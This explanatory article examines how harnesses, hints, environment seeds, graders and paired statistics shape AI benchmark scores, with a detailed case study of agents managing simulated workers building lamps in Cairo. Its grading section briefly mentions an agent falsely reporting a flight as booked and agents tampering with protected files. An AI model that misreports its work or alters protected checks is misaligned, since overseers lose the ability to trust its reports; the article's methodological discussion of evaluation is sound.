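# How Harness Design, Hints, Seeds and Grading Change Measured AI Capability

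## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies, governments and journalists rely on them to compare models. The score usually appears as a single percentage.

Older benchmarks consisted mostly of questions. The evaluator sent each question to a language model, and a short program compared the model's answer with a key. Many newer benchmarks have the model carry out a task, such as repairing a fault in a program, finding one drug dose in a long patient history or playing an unfamiliar game. A language model can't do any of this on its own, because it only produces text. Other software has to show it the task, run the commands it writes, return the results and ask for the next step. A model in such a loop is called an agent,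 and the software around it is called the harness or, in many sources, the scaffold.

Definitions of a harness differ mainly in how many parts they divide it into. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, lists the system prompt (standing instructions that the model sees before any task), the tools, the rules for planning and retrying, the enforcement of an answer format and the computing environment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides much the same machinery into six parts. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, uses only three procedures, which build the text that the model sees, carry out the model's action and record the result, and decide whether to stop. The harness repeats these procedures in order until the third ends the attempt.

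A score therefore belongs to a system, meaning a model and a harness together. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists the same model at 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent harness, which lets a model act, from an evaluation harness, the surrounding infrastructure that launches the tasks, keeps the records and collects the grades. "Harness" by itself usually means the agent harness.

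### One run from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from public Python projects. The agent gets a written report of a bug and a copy of the code, and has to change the code to fix the bug. A run, which some sources call a trial, is one attempt by one system at one task.

At the start of the run, the harness adds the evaluator's system prompt, and perhaps some advice on how to proceed, to the fault report. Evaluators' prompts differ even for plain questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Only two of the four included an instruction to think step by step.

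The evaluator can also include help in the task text. The hint level is the amount of task-specific help, from none to most of a solution. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had models manage two simulated workers who build desk lamps in Cairo, once with only the assignment and once with a one-page note on where to buy parts and who can wire them. Some facts in their task change from one version to the next, such as the stock of shops that nobody had visited in real life. An environment seed is the number that fixes those facts, so two models given the same seed face the same city. A bug-fixing task in SWE-bench Verified needs no such seed because the code is the same every time.

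Next, the harness gives the model its tools, which are a code search, a file editor and a command line. The evaluator chooses the tools and how to present them. Wang and colleagues built a harness that can present them in two ways. The model either sees every tool with a full description or has to search for a tool before it can call it, which gives it less to read but adds a step.

To produce an answer, a language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and software draws one, over and over. The evaluator sets the temperature, which controls how often the draw departs from the most likely fragment, and often the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes to itself before it answers. The default temperature in the four GPQA-Diamond implementations ranged from 0 to 1. A sampling seed is a number meant to fix these draws so that a run can be repeated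 exactly, but it often fails. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government AI institutes from ten members warn that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Epoch AI also found that the reasoning-effort setting never properly reached one provider hosting an open OpenAI model, so all three effort levels performed the same there.

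The model's reply is text, and the harness has to find a command in it. If the model chooses the right action but misplaces a bracket, a strict parser rejects the command and a lenient one repairs it. Whoever writes the parser therefore decides how much formatting errors count against a model. The harness of *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, rejected 3.3% of tool calls across 14 models for breaking its format rules, and the rate differed between models.

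A benchmark score depends partly on how failed commands and dropped connections are handled. After a failed command, the harness may show the model the error and let it try again, or it may end the run. OpenAI notes that a model may fail some long tasks in a bare harness but complete them in one that tracks progress and retries failed steps. A dropped connection isn't the model's fault, but the evaluator still has to decide how to record it. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, which substantially lowered the scores of hosts that kept rejecting requests. For its regular results, Epoch AI normally doesn't report a score until the errors are gone.

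The record of a run grows with every file the model opens and every error message. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long task the harness has to shorten the record, either by cutting off the oldest part or by replacing it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The choice can make a large difference to the score. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched to compaction. The score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output text, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). OpenAI was testing its own model, and the figures don't separate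 the effects of the two changes.

The run ends when the model signals that it has finished or hits a limit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allowed 50 steps on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 120 seconds for each. Wang and colleagues allowed an hour for a whole medical task. A tight limit is likely to lower the score of a slow, methodical model more than that of a quick one.

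The last component is the grader, which turns the finished run into a score. SWE-bench Verified uses a test suite, and the agent's change has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Other benchmarks may use an exact match with an answer key, a person, or a second language model with written criteria. A grader can check what the agent wrote or the outcome of its actions, and these can differ. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports a flight as booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. The evaluator also decides how much credit partial success gets. *Harness-Bench* (2026) describes a data-cleaning task in which the agent gets everything right except the final report. Its grader gives this run 0.79, but would give it zero if the agent had also tampered with protected files. An all-or-nothing grader would give zero in both cases.

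A benchmark score is usually an average of the results from graded runs. The average may not cover every task in the benchmark. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its 2025 models, because of trouble with the computing environments. If each task gets several runs, the evaluator can count a task as solved when any run succeeds or only when all of them do. A system that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries and a 42% chance of three successes.

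The harness, hint level, limits and grader make up the condition of an evaluation. Two scores from different conditions may differ for any of the reasons above, even when the model is the same.

### Reading the number

Differences between scores are measured in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 44% is four percentage points, or a 10% increase over the original score. Announcements sometimes quote whichever figure sounds larger.

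Some of any difference between benchmark scores is due to chance. Suppose a model answers 77% of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. With another 198 questions of the same kind, it might have scored 74% or 81%. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a single pass through n questions with a proportion p correct, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is about three percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score, so from roughly 71% to 83%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate on questions of that kind.

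Epoch AI ran an open OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It made little of this result because chance can produce a six-point gap on 198 questions. A paired comparison can often give a more precise estimate from the same data. When both models or setups have been tested on the same questions or seeds, the evaluator analyses the difference on each one, so a question that is hard for both no longer adds noise.

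However, standard errors do not cover choices about how the model is tested and graded. If a strict parser rejects a tenth of a model's commands, adding more tasks and runs will make the score more precise but will not remove the parser's effect on it.

### When a change of harness changes the ranking

Giving every model the same treatment sometimes keeps these factors from affecting a comparison, but not always. The invented scores below show two models in a plain harness, then two possible sets of results for them in a richer one.

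| | Plain harness | Richer harness, equal gains | Richer harness, unequal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 62% | 54% |
| Model B | 44% | 56% | 64% |

With equal gains, both models rise by 12 points. Model A leads by six points before and after, so an evaluator who tried only one of the two harnesses would still rank the models correctly. With unequal gains, the average rise is again 12 points, but Model A gains four and Model B gains 20, so Model B now leads by ten. Perhaps Model B kept losing track of long tasks and the richer harness writes summaries for it, while Model A never needed them. An interaction occurs when a change of condition helps some models more than others, as it does here.

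Wang and colleagues measure the interaction by treating each score as the sum of the overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the harness, the interaction, and run-to-run variation. In the unequal case, the overall average is 53%. Model B averages one point above that across the two harnesses, and the richer harness averages six points above it across the two models. With no interaction, Model B would therefore score 60% in the richer harness. It scores 64%, and the extra four points are the interaction. Comparing only the models' averages, 54% for Model B and 52% for Model A, would hide Model A's lead in the plain harness.

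A study that uses only one harness cannot detect an interaction between model and harness. According to Zhang and colleagues, the smallest design that can is a grid of two models by two harnesses, with the same task order, computing environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules in all four cells. Even a grid can miss differences between models if the tasks are too hard. When every model scores near zero, which is called a floor effect, the scores don't distinguish the models, and a gap may appear only when a better harness or a hint raises some of the scores.

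### Three questions people bring to a score

People who look up a benchmark score may want to know which of two models does better under equal conditions, how much a model can do at its best, or how well a product works as shipped. Each question requires different test conditions, and evaluators disagree about which harness makes a comparison fair.

To compare models under equal conditions, an evaluator tries to keep everything except the model the same. *Claw-Eval* runs every model through identical code, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. Evaluators still have to judge which conditions must be equal. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which varies harnesses as well as models, gives every model and harness the same tool permissions, resource budgets and conditions for ending a run, but lets each harness keep its own prompts and way of managing context.

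Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. The evaluator rewrites instructions, tries other tools, raises the reasoning effort and reads failed runs for signs that the model misunderstood the task. The International Network uses the term a little more broadly, for drawing out whatever level of ability the evaluation is about. Because the harness can end up fitted to the test, the Network advises evaluators to tune on one part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and to take the reported score from a separate part that they have not looked at. For claims about a model's best performance, OpenAI's standard is the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.

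A test of a shipped product uses the harness customers get, including its faults. The Network recommends prompts, an interaction style and task complexity close to real use. Safeguards probably stay on, so a needless refusal counts as a failure, whereas an evaluator measuring the model's upper limit might have reason to switch them off. Results go out of date quickly because product harnesses change between releases, and *Claw-Eval* avoids product harnesses because nobody can reproduce the score after an update. Evaluators may also combine runs differently. For agents that deal with customers, Anthropic points to the chance that several attempts all succeed, which was 42% over three tries for the system with a 75% success rate.

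## A case study: one simulated task with and without a hint

In the desk-lamp task from Cairo, the hint, the seed, the harness and the grader all affect the same score. Ahmed and Khalil released the transcripts and audits along with the counts, so readers can often trace a result to a particular decision. They call the work a case study. *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (Gerring, 2004) defines a case study as an intensive study of a single unit that aims to generalise to a larger set of units. The unit here is one task, which two agents attempted in five versions of a city.

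### The attempt in Cairo

The simulated task began as a real job, in which Ahmed and Khalil gave GPT-6.1 Sol 7,000 Egyptian pounds and two human workers in Cairo and asked it to make as many USB desk lamps as possible. The model directed the workers by chat over five shifts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as nearly matching the more expensive GPT-6 Astra at professional work and computer use.

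Sol's workers built two lamps. One shop had five suitable stands at 180 pounds each, but Sol bought only one and never went back for the others. After the first lamp worked, Sol waited 24 hours before sending out a batch of lamp heads (the lights with their wiring) to be made. It never told the workers when to leave for the client's address, and at 16:25 one of them suggested going. Roughly 63 phone calls and emails to shops produced no usable quote.

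### The simulated city

Memphis is a simulation of this job. A separate instance of Sol, called the world model, plays the workers, shopkeepers, technicians and traffic. When the agent sends a worker to a shop, the world model decides what happens there and writes the worker's reply. A run of the final version took 137 to 255 calls to the world model. The authors abandoned earlier versions that relied on hand-written rules and a fixed set of worker actions.

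The world model works from a file of facts about prices, stock, fares and technicians' terms, much of it taken from the real chats and receipts. It also has a list of how often things went wrong in Cairo; for example, technicians and shops missed three of five promised wiring times. The workers had made mistakes too, but the world model never produced any on its own, so the software draws workers' mistakes at random.

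The real workers saw only part of the city, so the environment seed sets the rest, using values from plausible ranges. It also sets how many heads a technician can wire in a day, from 8 to 19. The study used five seeds, numbered 10 to 14, and ran each with and without the hint. The seed doesn't fix the agent's messages or the world model's responses, so two runs on the same seed can diverge from the first message.

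The simulated job has one shift on a Thursday and another on a Sunday, and the lamps must reach the client by 17:00 on Sunday. The authors treat fewer than nine lamps as falling short. Sol also does the grading. A lamp counts only if the workers assembled it during the run, it stays in one piece when carried, has no bare wires, and holds the light high enough to read and write by over an area the size of an A4 sheet. A lamp doesn't count if the grader doubts that its construction would work.

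Ahmed and Khalil developed the simulator in rounds of ten runs, one per seed at each hint level. After most rounds, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited every run for faults in the simulator or the grading, and they fixed what it found. They stopped at the 18th round, the first to meet three conditions: no audit judged that an error had probably changed a lamp count, every count was within one lamp of the range the auditor considered fair, and the auditors' expected counts averaged within half a lamp of the actual ones. None of these conditions favors a large effect of the hint. But Ahmed and Khalil used the same five seeds throughout and kept none in reserve, so the simulator may be fitted to those seeds.

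### What the hint did for Sol

The table gives the number of lamps delivered in the final version of the simulator. Sol ran once per seed at each hint level. Opus, added as a second agent, ran three times, and its counts are listed in round order.

| Seed | Sol, no hint | Sol, hint | Opus, no hint | Opus, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 7 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 7, 7 |
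| 12 | 0 | 9 | 0, 2, 8 | 8, 6, 9 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 12 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 5, 3 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

With the hint, Sol's average rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps, and it did better on every seed, by 6 to 12 lamps. Two earlier audited rounds, on slightly different versions of the simulator, gave average gains of 8.4 and 8.8 lamps, so the final round's gain of 8.2 was not a fluke.

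The hint is a page of notes written as if by a previous project manager. It names the streets of the electronics market and explains that most lights sold there need 12 volts, which a cheap cable can supply from a USB port. It adds that shop staff know electricians but will recommend them only in person, and that phone-accessory shops sell holders that can carry a small light. The rest of the page lists what went wrong for earlier managers. They turned down ready-made stands at 150 to 220 pounds as too expensive, then lost hours on supports made from bottles and folded paper. They also ordered the heads too late and left late for the delivery.

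Sol made these same mistakes without the list. On seed 12, within 15 minutes of starting work on Thursday, Sol rejected five folding stands and five clamp arms as possible supports because it compared the price of a stand with the price of an electrical part. On Sunday, its workers strapped the lights to water bottles about 11 centimetres above the desk, and none of the lamps counted. On seed 11, Sol found the right parts and the right technician but didn't order the heads until 14:19 on Sunday, and at the deadline two finished lamps were still two minutes from the client's door. The budget was large enough, since even the runs that reached nine lamps with the hint left at least 700 pounds unspent.

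The hint included street names and a warning about stands. No newcomer to Cairo could be expected to know which street sells LED modules, but a competent manager with 7,000 pounds should notice that a 180-pound stand is cheap. Sol therefore mainly lacked information if most of the gain came from the street names, and judgement if most of it came from the warning. Sol received either the whole page or no hint, so the study can't separate the two effects, although the transcripts suggest that both mattered.

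### The second agent

The hint helped Opus much less, raising its average from 2.2 lamps to 4.6. Even that gain is uncertain, because the measured benefit was 0.0 lamps in the first round, 4.6 in the second and 2.6 in the third. An evaluator who ran only one round could have concluded that the hint was useless to Opus or that it quadrupled Opus's output, depending on the round.

These swings come mostly from repeated runs on the same seed. Without the hint, Opus delivered eight lamps on seed 13 in the first round, after ordering 20 light strips online on the Thursday. In the second round, it bought five low cradles that it had called too short, and delivered nothing that counted. In the third, it bought 18 LED modules without arranging a technician, then asked the workers to do the wiring, and they refused.

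Differences among the three runs on each seed account for 88% of the variance in Opus's lamp counts without the hint. Variance here is measured by the sum of the squared distances of the 15 counts from their overall mean, and the 88% is the share that comes from runs differing from their own seed's average. If all five seeds were equally hard, this share would be about 71% on average, because with only three runs per seed, the seed averages would still differ by luck. The counts therefore show no sign that some seeds were harder than others for Opus without the hint. With the hint, the share was 51%. The count was zero in all three runs on seed 10 and at least six in every run on seed 12, which looks more like a real difference between the seeds.

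Some of the zeros were near misses. In the first round with the hint, Opus had 13 lamps built on seed 13, all using a type of LED board whose voltage it had guessed. On seed 11 it had seven built with the lights held on by rubber bands, so the lights slid when anyone carried the lamp. The grader accepted none of the 20. If it had accepted them all, the average for that round would have been 5.6 lamps instead of 1.6, and the measured benefit of the hint would have been 4.0 instead of 0.0. The grader applied its standard correctly, but when an agent has a whole batch built the same way, a single mistake can make every lamp fail, which makes the count very noisy.

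The comparison may also favour Sol, because Ahmed and Khalil wrote the hint around Sol's mistakes and Opus tended to fail differently. Opus fell short of nine lamps in 27 runs, and in 22 of those it was limited by the number of stands. It would buy every tall stand in two or three districts and never send a worker to the others. In one run, a worker offered to search a district where two shops sold tall stands, and Opus said no. The hint includes a warning that stands are scarce but nothing about which districts have more of them. A hint written around Opus's mistakes would presumably have covered this, and might have helped Opus more than Sol. Still, Opus did not always use the advice it had. On seed 12, it turned down 13 tall folding stands as too low without asking how high they were.

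The models also ran in different harnesses, Sol in Codex and Opus in Claude Code, each made by the model's own developer. Both agents had the same task tools and a reasoning effort labelled medium. Sol also simulated the city and graded the lamps, which could have made the simulation easier for another instance of Sol to read. Without the hint, Opus scored within the range of Sol's audited rounds, which the authors take as weak evidence against a large effect of this kind.

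The study therefore can't show that the models alone caused the unequal gains, but it supports the claim that the hint helped Sol in its harness more than Opus in its own. The 95% interval for the hint's benefit is 6.6 to 10.2 lamps for Sol and 0.3 to 4.4 for Opus, so this is an interaction like the one in the previous section's invented table. It is less clear whether the ranking also reversed. Opus led by 1.2 lamps without the hint and trailed by 4.6 with it, but Sol had averaged as many as 2.4 lamps without the hint in an earlier round. Both systems scored close to the floor without the hint, and Opus's small lead could easily be noise.

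### How far one case goes

Flyvbjerg (2006) argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that, contrary to a common objection, a single example can support a general conclusion, depending on the case and how the researcher chose it. For example, one demonstration that a piece of lead and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum tube was enough to refute the theory that heavier things fall faster.

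Memphis is a counterexample to two general claims about evaluation, that a hint given to every system leaves the gaps between them unchanged and that a fixed environment seed makes a run repeatable. The transcripts also show how the hint had its effect, from a price comparison on Thursday morning to a light strapped to a bottle on Sunday. An average over a thousand tasks would give a better estimate of how much hints help, but on its own it would not show why they help.

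Memphis is weaker evidence of the usual size of such effects because of how the case was chosen. Flyvbjerg describes sociologists who studied whether prosperous workers lose their working-class identity. They went to Luton, a wealthy industrial town where that was most likely to have happened, and found the identity intact, which suggested that it would survive in less prosperous places too. Ahmed and Khalil did roughly the reverse. They started from a job at which Sol had failed, built the simulation out of the obstacles it had met, and wrote a page of advice about its errors. One would expect a large gain from this procedure, so 8.2 lamps is probably closer to the upper end of what a one-page hint can do than to the middle. Estimating a typical effect requires experiments on many tasks with hints that aren't fitted to one model.

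### Grading the lamps and auditing the runs

The grading standard changed during development, and one of the changes affects how much the hint appears to help. In the 13th round, Sol built eight lamps on seed 12 without the hint, and the grader rejected all of them under a threshold that the authors later removed. Counting those eight lamps would have raised that round's average without the hint from 1.8 lamps to 3.4 and reduced the benefit of the hint from 8.4 lamps to 6.8, with no change in the agent's work.

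For each audit, an instance of Opus read every exchange with the world model, looked for points where the simulator or the grader had changed what happened, and gave one of four verdicts. "Fair" means that nothing outside the agent's control changed the count. "Mostly fair" means that there was one possible error, but it probably didn't change the count. "Partly fair" means that an error plausibly changed the count, and "not fair" means that one probably did. In Sol's final round, seven runs were fair, two mostly fair and one partly fair. In the partly fair run, a simulated technician refused three times to commit to a further batch of heads that the facts file allowed, and the auditor estimated a 45% or so chance that this reduced the number of lamps.

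Of Opus's 30 runs, 24 were labeled fair, five mostly fair and one partly fair. One of the five should have been labeled "not fair" by the study's own definition, because a simulated worker left a shop without being shown its last tall stand, and the auditor estimated a chance of about 60% that the run lost a lamp as a result. With the correct label, that run's round, in which the hint had no measured benefit, would have failed the study's conditions for accepting a round.

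A human reviewer then checked four of the audits, with help from a language model, and agreed with the verdict in three. Of the 19 errors that the auditors had reported in these runs, the reviewer accepted 13, rejected five, and accepted one while doubting its effect on the count. Twelve of the 13 were inconsistencies in the records, which the auditors leave out when they work out how many lamps a run should have produced. The auditors had said that the other seven of the 19 errors made the task too easy or too hard, and the reviewer fully accepted only one of these. The auditor had given each of the five rejected errors at most a 3% chance of having changed a count. The review therefore supports the auditors' findings about the records more than their judgement about what affected the score, though four audits are a small sample.

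Classifying the failures was even harder. The authors judged that Sol had stopped looking for a scarce part too early in seven of its 15 runs without the hint. Two models classified the same runs from the audits, with the run names removed, and both put the number at 14. Across both agents, the two models' labels matched each other in 107 of 120 cases and matched the authors' labels less often. The mistake that appears most common therefore depends on who labelled the runs.

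One error in Memphis was in the facts file that the auditors checked the runs against, so they could not have caught it. Lateness was common in Cairo, and any technician in the simulation should have been late about as often. But the file made only one technician unpunctual, the one across the city who had wired the real batch. The technicians who did the wiring in the final round kept all 20 of their promised times, as the file specified, so every audit passed them. Ahmed and Khalil noticed the problem only when they compared how often each kind of setback occurred in the simulation and in the real chats.

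The error favours the plan in the hint, which depends on a technician. One estimate of the effect adds delays at the real rate to the recorded timelines of Sol's five runs with the hint. With delays of 30 to 60 minutes, the loss is only about 0.04 lamps per run, because Sol had ordered the heads days before it needed them. If promises for the day of collection slipped by about two hours instead, the loss would be 1.2 to 2.3 lamps, which could reduce the benefit of the hint from 8.2 lamps to six or seven. Other errors made the simulation harder than Cairo. All 44 long car rides in Sol's final round ran late, compared with four of six in reality, and workers' first requests for an item failed 83% of the time, compared with 63% in reality. There is no estimate of how those errors affected the scores.

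More runs would not fix any of this. Ahmed and Khalil prove that an agent's expected score in the simulation can differ from its expected score in the real city by at most

R × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

where R is the highest possible score, H is the number of steps, and each ε is the average difference at that step between the probabilities of what happens next in the real city and in the simulation. The differences come from rates estimated on a few real events, from guesses about places that the workers never saw, and from the world model's departures from its instructions. The bound is loose for a task this long. With a difference of just 1% at each of 137 steps, the sum is already above one, and the bound then allows any score at all. The only direct check is a comparison with real attempts, and so far there has been one, which produced two lamps.

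## The statistics of paired comparisons

Pairing the runs by seed does not change Sol's average gain of 8.2 lamps in Memphis, but it does change the standard error of that gain. The same algebra applies to the more common case of two models that answer the same questions.

### The variance of a difference

The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. Suppose that systems A and B attempt the same question, and let a and b be the amounts by which their scores on it differ from their own averages. The gap between the two scores then differs from the average gap by a − b, and

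(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaged over all questions, a² gives the variance of A's scores, b² gives the variance of B's, and ab gives their covariance. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to do well on the same questions and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. A mean over n independently chosen questions has 1/n of the variance of a single question, so the variance of the difference between the two mean scores is

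[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The standard error of the difference between A's and B's mean scores is the square root of the variance of that difference. If A and B had each answered a separate set of n questions, the covariance between their scores would be zero. Giving them the same n questions subtracts twice the covariance, divided by n, from the variance.

Correlation, written ρ, is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. When A and B have equal variances, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance, as doubling the number of questions would. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the results on each question, because two published averages are not enough to calculate the covariance.

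### Pairing by question

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this method to language models. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the standard error reflects uncertainty about a model's skill at questions of that kind. A model's score on a question is its expected score plus random variation from sampling an answer. This variation is independent between models, so only the expected scores contribute to the covariance. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models.

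In Miller's example, the two models' expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and each model's actual score on a question equals its expected score. Each variance is 1/12, so the variance of the difference without pairing is 1/6. The covariance is 1/24, and subtracting it twice leaves 1/12, half the unpaired figure. Miller prints 1/9, a reduction of only a third, and this arithmetic error carries over into the paper's sample-size examples.

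Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing reduces the standard error across more than 100,000 pairs of real models. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models of similar ability was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between single answers from the two models. Readers can therefore use the standard error of one score as a quick check on a published lead. For example, if two systems each solve about 75% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with one run per task, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so a lead of less than 3.8 points could easily be chance.

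Wang also separated question noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from sampling noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Pairing mainly removes question noise, while averaging several answers per question removes sampling noise. The table shows how pairing and averaging work together on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It gives the score difference that two typical models scoring near 50% would need for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

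| Analysis | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Each step reduces only one of the two kinds of noise. After pairing, sampling noise was usually the larger of the two, so extra answers were often worth collecting. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training, both from the same starting point. The unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. In the paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

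Averaging over reruns of a benchmark can't remove question noise, which is the variation due to the choice of questions, and the spread of the totals across reruns doesn't measure it. Suppose two models each give the same answers every time they take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The spread between reruns is zero, but with 100 fresh questions, either count could easily change by five. The rerun spread is the right error bar only when those particular questions are the ones of interest, as with a list of open problems in mathematics.

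Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. This moves the noise from the part of the variance that averaging repeated answers can remove to the part that it can't. If the answer is a single token (one fragment of text), the evaluator can instead use the probability that the model gives to the correct token as the score, which requires no sampling.

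The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP, a reading test, rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The remedy is to treat each passage as one unit. The same applies to repeated runs on one seed, so 15 Opus runs on five seeds count as five units.

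### Pairing by seed

In a simulated task, runs can be paired by environment seed instead of by question. Sharma (2025, *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*) tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government learns a tax policy. One version of the government could also learn to pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained and evaluated both versions on the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs in all.

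Sharma's theorem is the variance formula with seeds in place of questions. With n seeds, pairing lowers the variance of the estimated effect by 2/n times the covariance between the two outcomes on a seed. Sharma restates this as an effective sample size, the number of unpaired runs that would give the same precision as r paired ones:

r × (σ₁² + σ₀²) / (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)

Here σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the two outcomes across seeds. If they are equal, the expression simplifies to r/(1 − ρ). The measured correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's objective and the outcome. At 0.68 each run is worth about three unpaired runs, and at 0.99 it is worth about 100.

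The basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039 under a government that aimed at both output and equality. The paired 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027. An analysis of the same 44 runs that ignored the pairing gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, so it was unclear whether inequality fell or rose. For output per person, the unpaired interval was ten times as wide as the paired one.

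The correlations are this high because, in this design, the seed determined the starting conditions, the shocks and the course of training, and the two governments differed by only one policy. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the economy towards one of a few tax regimes, and that the basic income then makes only a local adjustment. Runs that share a seed are much less likely to stay correlated when agents write their own messages and choose their own actions.

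The lamp counts from Memphis show how much pairing by seed reduces the standard error. With the hint, Sol delivered 10, 7, 9, 13 and 7 lamps on the five seeds, and without it 4, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The variances are 6.2 and 3.0, and the covariance is 1.75 (each sum is divided by four, one less than the number of seeds, because the means come from the same data). The unpaired standard error of the difference in means is the square root of (6.2 + 3.0)/5, or 1.36 lamps. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances leaves 5.7, so the paired standard error is the square root of 5.7/5, or 1.07 lamps. The next table compares this with the results for Opus.

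| Effect of the hint | Sol, one run per seed | Opus, first round | Opus, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in lamps | 8.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Correlation across seeds | 0.41 | −0.25 | 0.79 |
| Standard error, unpaired | 1.36 | 2.26 | 1.58 |
| Standard error, paired | 1.07 | 2.53 | 1.18 |

For Sol, pairing five seeds reduced the standard error to what eight seeds would have given without pairing. But the confidence interval barely narrowed, from 5.1 to 11.3 lamps unpaired to 5.2 to 11.2 paired. With so few seeds, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so statisticians multiply it by a value from the t distribution instead of the usual two. This multiplier is 2.78 for five pairs and 2.31 for two separate groups of five, which offsets most of the reduction in standard error.

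In Opus's first round, pairing made the estimate less precise. Opus delivered eight lamps on seed 12 with the hint, eight on seed 13 without it, and none in the other eight runs. Each success was therefore paired with a zero, which makes the covariance −3.2. The variance of the difference is calculated by subtracting twice the covariance, so a negative covariance increases the error. The correlation is −0.25, but with five seeds its 95% interval extends from roughly −0.9 to 0.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

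Pairing runs by seed helps when the seed fixes something that both runs encounter and that affects their scores. If only one agent sends a worker to a shop, for example, fixing that shop's stock doesn't help the comparison. In Memphis, much of the city is also the same on every seed. Ahmed and Khalil sorted the simulator's log entries by the businesses they mention. Among the entries from Sol's runs that name any business, 75% with the hint and 67% without it name only the 23 businesses known from the real job. Most of the simulator's data about those businesses doesn't change with the seed.

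Two tasks with the same name don't always form a valid pair. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a planned comparison in which one side received a modified copy of a code repository and the other received the original. Jarmak rejected the pairing because the tasks were different, even though their names matched.

### Several runs on each seed

Because two agents on the same seed part ways at their first different action, one run reveals little about how hard the seed is. Averaging several runs per seed brings the shared part back into view. Let x be a system's expected score on a seed, σ² its run-to-run variance on a fixed seed, and K the number of runs per seed for each system. Miller's formula for repeated answers, applied to seeds, gives the variance of the mean difference as

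[Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K] / n

The correlation between the two systems' seed averages is

Cov(x_A, x_B) / √[(Var(x_A) + σ_A²/K) × (Var(x_B) + σ_B²/K)]

The covariance doesn't depend on K, but the correlation rises with K because the noise in the denominator shrinks. For example, suppose the seed accounts for a quarter of the variance of a single run and the two systems' expected scores have a correlation of 0.8. Single runs then have a correlation of 0.2, averages of three runs 0.4, and averages of ten about 0.6.

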